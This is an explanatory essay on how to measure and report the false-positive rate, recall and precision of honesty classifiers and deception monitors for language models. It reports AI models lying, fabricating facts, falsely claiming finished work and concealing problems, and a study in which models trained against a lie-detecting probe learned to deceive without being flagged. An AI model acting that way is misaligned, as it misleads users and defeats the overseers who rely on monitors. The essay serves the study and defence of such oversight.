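Setting the threshold also introduces error. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and, in each, chose the loosest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the negatives. The true FPR exceeded 5% in about half of the datasets. They instead propose ranking the scores of held-out negatives and setting the threshold high enough in the ranking that the true FPR has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit.

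This safety margin lowers recall. With a 1% limit and 1,000 honest outputs, the rule allows four of them to score above the threshold instead of ten, and the recall of the hypothetical detector with a ROC AUC of 0.95 falls from 50% to about 40%. With 10,000 honest outputs, the rule allows 83 instead of 100, and recall is about 47%. With fewer than 299 honest outputs, no threshold satisfies the rule.

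### How many lies a test needs

The number of lies in the test limits how accurately recall can be measured in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive trajectories at its strictest threshold, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 10% to 34% (or from 8% to 35% by a more cautious, exact method).

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 positives are enough to measure a recall of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points, and a recall of 50% to within about 10. It adds that finding 100 positives may be the main difficulty when they are rare. If one output in a thousand is a lie, a team would have to label about 100,000 ordinary outputs to find 100 lies. Researchers can get lies more easily by instructing or training models to lie, as Cooney and colleagues did, but a detector's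 recall on those lies may differ from its recall on lies that arise without such instruction or training.

### Turns, attempts and trajectories

An FPR also depends on the unit of count. If a monitor checks an honest trajectory n times and raises a false alarm with probability p at each check, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Gao's example, a 5% false-positive rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive over ten independent checks and a 64% chance over twenty. With a rate of 1% per turn, the chance is 15% over 16 independent turns.

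False alarms may well not be independent, since an unusual topic could set off the monitor at every turn. Without independence, the rate per trajectory can range from p, if the alarms always occur together, to n × p (capped at 100%), if no trajectory has more than one. A rate of 5% per check therefore gives 5% to 50% over ten checks, and a rate of 1% per turn gives 1% to 16% over 16 turns.

This is the range for AgentDecept's falsification probe, whose threshold flags 1% of neutral turns in trajectories that average 16 turns. If Zhang and colleagues calculated the probe's ROC AUC of 0.979 over whole trajectories, the share of honest trajectories it flags is probably near the bottom of the range, because a probe that catches only 19% of deceptive trajectories while flagging more than 2.6% of honest ones can't have a ROC AUC that high.

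Counting turns instead of trajectories leaves the required test size almost unchanged. To flag no more than 1% of honest trajectories with 16 independent turns each, a monitor must flag no more than 0.063% of turns. Certifying that rate takes 4,770 turns, or about 298 trajectories, almost the same number as before. If the turns within a trajectory resemble each other, they provide less information than the same number of independent turns, so m in the sample-size rule should count trajectories.

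The number of false alarms also depends on how often a monitor makes a decision. The detectors in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* make one every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so an FPR of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day and an FPR of 1% produces about 29. A detector that made one decision an hour would produce far fewer at the same FPR.

### Thresholds in a new setting

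The calculations so far assume that the outputs used to set a threshold resemble those it will later be used on. Gao tested monitors on four datasets where this assumption might not hold. For each dataset, Gao trained one monitor on the visible text, one on a model's activations and one on both. Gao then set thresholds on separate negative cases, using the ranking method above to keep the FPR below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and finalized them before the test.

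The table shows the monitors that used both text and activations. "Positive" means the event in the second column, not dishonesty.

| Dataset | What the monitor predicts | Negative cases used to set the threshold | ROC AUC | Recall at the 5% limit (actual FPR) | Recall at the 10% limit (actual FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A prompt is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
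| LASR | A model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | An agent will follow instructions planted by an attacker | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | An agent will fail a task on a website | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao's target was 80% recall at both limits, and none of these monitors reached it. On the first two datasets, monitors with a ROC AUC above 0.93 still missed more than a quarter of the positives at the 5% limit.

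Small calibration sets explain part of this. The calibration set for Models Under Pressure had only 69 negatives, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them, and it flagged 0.7% of the test negatives. The normal model with equal spreads predicts a recall of 48% at that FPR for a ROC AUC of 0.957, and the measured recall was higher, at 64%. On LASR, the measured recall was 72%, also above the predicted 57%. These two results are therefore weaker evidence against ROC AUC than they first appear.

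A comparison between two monitors on Models Under Pressure is stronger evidence. The text-only monitor had a ROC AUC of 0.940, less than 0.02 below the combined monitor's, but its recall at the 5% limit was 38%, compared with 64% for the combined monitor. Its actual FPR was also slightly lower, at 0.3%, which accounts for some of the gap in recall.

The most striking failure was on AgentDojo, where a monitor that averages activations over the whole request had a ROC AUC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. Its recall was therefore almost certainly below 10%. However, the ROC AUC compares single attempts by the agent, while recall is measured by case. Each case covers ten attempts at the same task and counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt sets off the monitor. The monitors that Gao measured by case had ROC AUCs of only about 0.80.

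The unit being counted also affected the text-only monitor's recall. When Gao used only one attempt per case and reset the threshold, recall at the 5% false-positive limit was 36%, compared with 5% over ten attempts. This comparison is rough because the single attempts included only 14 positive cases.

With thresholds set for a 10% FPR limit, the AgentDojo monitors exceeded that limit in the test. The calibration data had put the activation monitor's FPR below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but it flagged 14 of 75 negative test cases, or 18.7%. The text-only and combined monitors each flagged 15, or 20.0%. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of the activation monitor flagging 14 or more would have been only 0.0017. The two sets contained different user tasks, which may have shifted the scores. More calibration data of the same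 kind would not have solved the problem.

An average FPR can also hide where the false alarms occur. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. Its FPR was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent negative cases. A 10% limit on the false-positive rate requires 29 and a 5% limit requires 59, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor raised no alarms, but Gao doesn't count this as a false-positive rate of zero.

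When Gao trained the activation monitor for LASR for partial AUC, its recall rose but its ROC AUC fell. Its actual FPR at the 10% limit also fell, from 8.7% to 6.7%. The version trained for the 5% limit had a recall of 57% at that limit, compared with 72% for the original. Gao had seen the test results before these experiments, so the one success shows only that ROC AUC and recall can move in opposite directions.

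The study has a single author, used small models such as Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and did not test for deception. Gao also cautions that the four datasets are not a random sample, so they don't show how often monitors fail in practice. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports ROC AUCs above 0.96 for deception probes on clean benchmarks but "profound fragility" when the data change. Thresholds for deception probes have also failed to transfer, as with the Apollo probe that Cooney and colleagues calibrated on everyday instructions.

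An operator can reset the threshold on recent honest outputs whenever the monitor, the model or the task changes. Berlin recalibrates each new release of a detector this way, using only harmless cases. On held-out transactions, the actual FPR was within 2.3% of its target (between about 0.98% and 1.02% for a target of 1%) at every level tested from 10% down to 0.1%. But those transactions came from the same dataset as the calibration data, so the result doesn't show how close the FPR would stay to its target in a different setting.

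### Lies among the "honest" outputs

Even a few labelling errors in a test set can distort a classifier's measured performance. In *Machine learning for transient discovery in Pan-STARRS1 difference imaging* (2015), astronomers deliberately flipped some labels on telescope detections. Flipping up to about 6% of the training labels barely changed how many real objects the classifier missed, but flipping even a small share of the test labels significantly affected its measured performance.

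The effect is especially large at a low FPR. Suppose graders label 10,000 outputs as honest but overlook 50 lies among them. A threshold with a true FPR of 0.1% flags about 10 of the honest outputs. If it also catches 62% of lies, like the hypothetical detector with σ = 2, it flags 31 of the 50. The test counts all 41 as false alarms and gives an FPR of 0.41%, four times the true rate. In general,

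measured FPR = (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR

where c is the share of lies among the outputs labelled honest. The detector with σ = 1 catches only 22% of lies at this threshold, so its measured FPR would be 0.21%. The better detector therefore looks worse. At a true FPR of 10%, the same 50 lies would hardly matter.

Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, measured this effect on customer accounts at Amazon's cloud business. Accounts found to be fraudulent only after a cutoff date kept the label "legitimate". At a threshold with a true FPR of 1%, the measured FPR was 2.9%.

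Tittelfitz took a public dataset in which 0.18% of card transactions were fraudulent and relabelled 30% of the frauds as legitimate. A true FPR of 1% was then measured as about 1.07%. The relative error is larger when the true FPR is lower. The hidden frauds made up about 0.05% of all transactions, so a detector that caught nearly all of them would have a measured FPR of about 0.15% when the true one was 0.1%.

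If some positives are labelled negative in the data used to set a threshold, the threshold will be too strict. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which scores have a mean of 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Positives make up 15% of the cases labelled negative. A threshold of 2.52 then appears to have an FPR of 5%, but its true FPR is 0.6% and its recall is 30%. The correct threshold for a 5% FPR is 1.64, which has a recall of 64%. Yao and colleagues propose a correction that requires experts to give a minimum estimate of how many labels are wrong.

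Tittelfitz warns against relabeling the highest-scoring "legitimate" cases as fraud until the total matches the known fraud rate, because this relabels real false alarms along with the mislabeled fraud. On the Amazon data, it made a true FPR of 1% look like 0%.

A safer method is to have someone review every flagged output labeled "honest" without seeing its score. In the example with 50 hidden lies, that means reading only 41 outputs. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the corrected FPR is about right. But the researcher shouldn't add the 31 newly found lies to the recall calculation, because it would still leave out the 19 hidden lies that scored below the threshold.

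Graders can also mislabel honest outputs as lies, which lowers the measured recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a language model that labels content of which 0.1% breaks a rule. Even if the labeller has an FPR of only 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false. An honesty classifier with a recall of 50% and an FPR of 1% would appear to have a recall of about 24% if it were tested against such labels and its errors were unrelated to the labeller's. Confirming that the labeller's FPR is that low would take thousands of outputs with verified labels, which is the same problem as measuring a low FPR for the classifier.

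### When there are too few honest outputs

A researcher without enough honest outputs can fit a curve to the available results and extend it to lower FPRs. This can produce an estimate with fewer outputs than the minimum sample sizes above, which apply to methods that choose a threshold from ranked scores, such as the one in *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018). However, the estimate depends on the choice of curve.

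Suppose a detector catches 85% of lies at a 10% FPR and 50% at a 1% FPR. The normal model with equal spreads fits both points. So does a straight line relating the log odds of recall to the log odds of the FPR, where the log odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). At an FPR of 0.01%, the normal model predicts a recall of 8% and the straight line predicts 3%. If one output in a thousand is a lie, those recalls give precisions of 45% and 25%. Results at FPRs of 1% and above can't show which prediction is right.

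Berlin extends a fitted curve in this way so that every score has an FPR, but says that the added points are not new statistical evidence. Gao does not extrapolate, and gives no figure when the data can't support one. Gao's policy is better for published results, because readers can easily mistake a predicted recall at a 0.01% FPR for a measured one.

A test set too small to measure a very low FPR can still support a claim about a higher one. With 23 negative cases, for example, a researcher could set the threshold at the highest negative score, report the recall there, and state with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 12%. A test with 500 honest outputs can't support a claim about an FPR of 0.1%, but it can support one about 1% if the outputs are independent, correctly labelled and similar to those the classifier will monitor.

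## What an honesty classifier should report when lies are rare

Researchers use honesty classifiers to compare detection methods, operators use them to raise alarms on live outputs, and developers may cite them as evidence that a model is honest. A report should lead with a different metric for each use.

### Which figure should lead

Research that compares methods should lead with recall at a fixed FPR, measured on the same outputs for every method, because methods with similar ROC AUCs can differ widely in recall at that FPR. It should also report ROC AUC, which takes almost no extra work and meets two objections that defenders of ROC AUC could raise. The first is that nobody knows which FPR future users will accept, a situation in which McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC AUC. The second is that recall at a 1% FPR hides a reversed ranking, which ROC AUC exposes.

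For an alarm on live outputs, the report should lead with flags per million outputs and precision at the chosen threshold, because reviewers need to know how many flags to expect and how many will be correct. Defenders of the ROC curve would object that precision falls when the model lies less, even if the classifier hasn't changed, so the operator has to state the assumed prevalence of lies. A stronger objection is that precision can't show whether the threshold is a good one, since a threshold with low precision can be worth using when missed lies do serious harm. The operator should choose the threshold based on the harm from each kind of error or the number of flags reviewers can check, and then report the resulting precision.

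A public claim that a model is honest should lead with an upper limit on the share of the model's outputs that are lies, including lies the classifier misses. A low flag rate isn't enough, because a classifier with low recall can produce one even when the model lies often. One objection is that a single rate counts a harmless exaggeration the same as a lie that hides a failed payment. A developer can address this by giving a separate limit for serious lies.

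### A filled-in example

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 20,000 honest and 400 dishonest responses. The developer set both thresholds using a separate set of honest responses, and the FPRs in the test happen to match their targets exactly. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | One response | One response |
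| False alarms among 20,000 honest responses | 200 | 20 |
| FPR | 1% (0.87% to 1.15%) | 0.1% (0.06% to 0.15%) |
| Lies caught, of 400 | 240 | 128 |
| Recall | 60% (55% to 65%) | 32% (28% to 37%) |
| Flags per million and precision, 1% prevalence | 15,900 flags, 38% | 4,190 flags, 76% |
| Flags per million and precision, 0.1% prevalence | 10,590 flags, 5.7% | 1,319 flags, 24% |
| Flags per million and precision, 0.01% prevalence | 10,059 flags, 0.6% | 1,032 flags, 3.1% |

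The report should state whether it counts turns or trajectories, because a 1% FPR per turn can mean a much higher FPR per trajectory. It should also define a lie, since definitions differ on whether a false statement that the model believes counts as one.

The numbers of honest and dishonest cases let readers check the intervals. The stricter threshold produced only 20 false alarms, so uncertainty in the FPR alone means the 24% precision could be anywhere from 17% to 34%. Developers should report results at two FPRs because the ROC curves of competing classifiers may cross between them. They should also include several prevalences because they rarely know the true one, and precision in the stricter column falls from 76% to 3.1% over a plausible range.

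The developer should also publish the full ROC curve, with a logarithmic FPR axis, so that readers who weigh errors differently or expect a different prevalence can choose their own thresholds. Publishing every score with its label would be even better.

Finally, the results should be split by type of case, as in this table.

| Type of case | Number tested | Flagged at 1% FPR | Flagged at 0.1% FPR |
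|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: false claim of finished work | 160 | 128 (80%) | 80 (50%) |
| Lie: invented source | 120 | 72 (60%) | 36 (30%) |
| Lie: concealed problem | 120 | 40 (33%) | 12 (10%) |
| Honest: ordinary reply | 17,000 | 85 (0.5%) | 3 (0.02%) |
| Honest: role-play or fiction | 1,000 | 70 (7%) | 11 (1.1%) |
| Honest: sincere error | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Honest: report of a failed task | 1,000 | 15 (1.5%) | 2 (0.2%) |

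Role-play, fiction and sincere errors are hard to classify because they contain false statements but no attempt to deceive. In this example, role-play and fiction make up 5% of the honest responses but cause 11 of the 20 false alarms at the stricter threshold. If they made up 20% of live traffic, replacing ordinary replies, the FPR would rise from 0.1% to 0.26%. Precision at a prevalence of 0.1% would then fall from 24% to 11%.

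The overall recall also depends on the mix of lies, which the developer chose. This classifier would be a poor safeguard against an agent that mostly conceals problems, because it catches only 10% of those lies at the stricter threshold. With 120 cases, the confidence interval for that figure is 6% to 17%.

### A benchmark designed for low prevalence

A medical benchmark reports some of these figures. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) describes RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus. This condition alters the lining of the gullet and raises the risk of cancer, so patients have regular examinations, and nearly all of the images show no cancerous changes.

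The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 positive ones (about 12%). To imitate routine examinations, the organizers resampled it 1,000 times, each time with all the normal images and one randomly drawn positive image for every 100 normal ones. They ranked the 11 finalists by precision at 90% recall. Fixing recall instead of the FPR suits a test in which a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

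The winning team, IMSY, had a ROC AUC of 0.920. Its precision at 90% recall was 32% on the full test set but only 3.5% when normal images outnumbered cancers 100 to 1, and no team reached 4% at that ratio. In a set of about 1,000 images with ten cancers, the system would find nine of the cancers and wrongly flag about 250 normal images.

The precision formula would have given nearly the same answer without resampling. A precision of 32% on the full set implies an FPR of about 27%, which gives a precision of 3.3% at 100 to 1. The resampling was more useful for showing how unstable the rankings were with so few positives. IMSY had the highest precision in 60% of the resampled sets, and the runner-up team, UT, had the highest in 30%.

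The choice of metric also changed the ranking. IMSY had the highest PR AUC on the full test set (0.822), but UT had the highest median PR AUC at the lower prevalence (0.532). IMSY ranked first by ROC AUC in 60.4% of the resampled sets, and first by precision in almost the same share.

UT's own tests show a different problem. Its system had a mean ROC AUC of 0.946 on held-out parts of the training data, but 0.771 on a separate development set. Its precision at 90% recall on the development set was 1.1%, barely above the about 1% expected from flagging every image. Testing on familiar data had hidden this weakness, as it had with Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes.

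### Checking precision and recall on live traffic

Precision is fairly easy to check after deployment. Suppose the invented classifier runs at its stricter threshold on a million live responses, of which 1,000 are lies. It flags 1,319 responses, 320 of which are lies. If reviewers label a random sample of 300 flags, they will find about 73 lies, for an estimated precision of 24%, give or take about 5 percentage points.

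Estimating recall takes much more labelling, because it depends on the 680 lies hidden among 998,681 unflagged responses, or about one in 1,470. A random sample of 300 unflagged responses has an 82% chance of containing no lies. If we found none, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of the unflagged responses are lies. But 1% would be about 10,000 missed lies, compared with 320 caught, so recall could be as low as 3%.

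To estimate the number of missed lies to within 50%, reviewers need to find about 16 of them, which means labeling around 23,500 responses. At two minutes per response, that would take about 780 hours. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate, because reviewers who mistook one honest response in a thousand for a lie would add about 23 honest responses to the count of 16 real missed lies.

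Sampling more heavily from responses that score just below the threshold reduces the number of labels needed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest this kind of approach for very rare failures, with a correction for the skewed sample. In the example, 9,271 responses score between the two thresholds, and 280 of them are lies. Labelling about 530 of these responses would turn up 16 lies. The other 400 missed lies score below the looser threshold, where only about one response in 2,470 is a lie, so finding 16 of them would still take almost 40,000 labels.

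Operators can also collect lies that people discover without the classifier and check how many of them it flagged. This takes little effort but probably overestimates recall, because people are more likely to notice obvious lies.

### From a flag rate to a claim about the model

A developer can estimate the prevalence of lies from the share of live outputs that the classifier flags. That share is the denominator of the precision formula, π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR. Solving for the prevalence gives

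π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The invented classifier flags 0.132% of responses at its stricter threshold. With a recall of 32% and an FPR of 0.1%, the formula gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. But the FPR could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.15%, and over that range the estimate falls from 0.22% to zero.

It would be safer for the developer to publish only an upper limit on the prevalence of lies. If every flag were correct, the prevalence would be the flag rate divided by recall. With recall at 28%, the lower end of its interval, the developer could say that no more than about 0.5% of responses are lies. This assumes that the classifier catches real lies as often as it catches test lies. If its recall on real lies were only 10%, the limit would be 1.3%.

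The same calculation helps interpret OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's monitor of the models' written reasoning flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and about 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on a separate internal dataset, so the precision may differ on real traffic.

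The table shows several possibilities for GPT-5 that all fit a flag rate of 2.1% and a recall of 84%.

| FPR on real traffic | Deceptive responses | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 77% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 5% |

A precision of 81% on real traffic would require an FPR of about 0.4%. Labelling a few hundred of the flagged production responses would show which row is most accurate. Without those labels, the figures support a claim that at most 2.5% of responses were deceptive, if the recall holds.

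The improvement over o3 is less sensitive to the FPR. If the monitor has the same recall and FPR on both models, the drop of 2.7 percentage points in flags means deception fell by about 3.2 or 3.3 points, whatever the FPR. OpenAI notes that the monitor's precision and recall combine relatively minor kinds of deception with more concerning ones, so neither figure shows how well it detects the serious cases.

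### Later figures from OpenAI

In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI repeated these deception tests on representative prompts and added two categories, one for unnecessary requests for confirmation. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI give that model's rates in real use. Language-model graders labelled only the last turn of each conversation. Per 100,000 of these turns, they flagged about 322 for fabricated facts, 259 for misrepresenting completed work, 247 for concealing uncertainty and 207 for lying about tools.

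These are flag rates, and Williams and colleagues caution that their graders may be imperfect. If the grader for lies about tools had an FPR of 0.1%, nearly half of its flags would be wrong. But a low flag rate also limits how high the FPR can be, and operators can calculate that limit without labelling any turns. The grader for false claims of working in the background flagged only 8.3 turns per 100,000, so its FPR on that traffic can't have been much above 0.008%.

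Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast such rates before a model's release. They took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next response, and graded the results. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 198 lies about tools per 100,000 turns, close to the observed 207. They underestimated fabricated facts, forecasting 127 per 100,000 turns when the observed rate was 322.

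They also tested a claim that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's production traffic. Their audit found none. The threshold comes from a sample of about 700,000 items and the assumption that the audit would detect any new type appearing at least ten times. A public claim about honesty should likewise state its limit, sample size and assumption about recall. The assumption matters because if the audit detected only half of the cases, the threshold would be about twice as high.

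For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports on a monitor that checks its internal coding agents for misaligned behaviour, a broader category than lying, and grades the severity from 0 to 4. The monitor's recall was 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, and 69% on 63 borderline transcripts.

OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, which reduces random variation in the monitor's answers but doesn't make up for having only 21 transcripts. Even a monitor that caught all 21 could have a true recall as low as 87%, at 95% confidence. If an earlier version of the monitor helped find the transcripts, the measured recall would be too high, because the set would not include the cases that version missed.

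To test how the monitor might handle unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI also removed one category at a time from its instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases a grade of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4, so they might never see most of these cases. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to escalate unusual lower-severity cases.

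IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or at most about one per 10,000 trajectories. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests by staff. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence of high recall, but only for problems that employees noticed.

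### When developers train against the detector

Recall can fall if developers use the classifier's flags to train the model, because the model may learn to lie in ways the classifier misses. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using models of up to 405 billion parameters. Preference learning trains a model on judgments about which of two responses is better. In their experiments, one response in each pair was truthful and the other deceptive.

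A probe flagged suspected lies. The researchers simulated an expensive reviewer who penalized flagged lies and a cheap reviewer who preferred unflagged lies to the truth. A flagged lie had about a 12% chance of being preferred to the truthful response, while an unflagged lie had a 73% chance. The trained model could therefore earn a high reward by being honest or by lying without setting off the probe.

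Hollinsworth and colleagues report ROC AUC, FPR and undetected deception, which is the share of the trained model's responses that GPT-4o judged deceptive and the probe did not flag. Undetected deception equals the prevalence of lies multiplied by the miss rate, so it is directly relevant to a claim about a model's honesty.

When the probe's training data matched the task, its ROC AUC was above 0.98 for every model. At 90% recall, its FPR was below 3% for models with more than a billion parameters. But with the probe set to 99% recall during training, undetected deception was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. The 99% recall applied to lies in the original data, while the undetected lies came from models trained against the probe. The researchers also measured undetected deception at a fixed probe score of 0.999, so a looser threshold might have caught some of these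 lies.

False alarms became much more common when the test data differed from the training data. For Qwen models, probes trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful responses at 90% recall. In another test, a probe trained on other models' responses flagged more than half of the truthful responses written by an 8-billion-parameter model.

These false alarms did less harm in training than they would in monitoring. In a cheaper version of the method, the researchers penalized every flagged response without sending it to the reviewer. Even with an FPR of up to about 50%, this version produced no more undetected deception than the standard one. In monitoring, if one output in a thousand were a lie, even a probe with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 3% would raise about 33 false alarms for every lie it caught.
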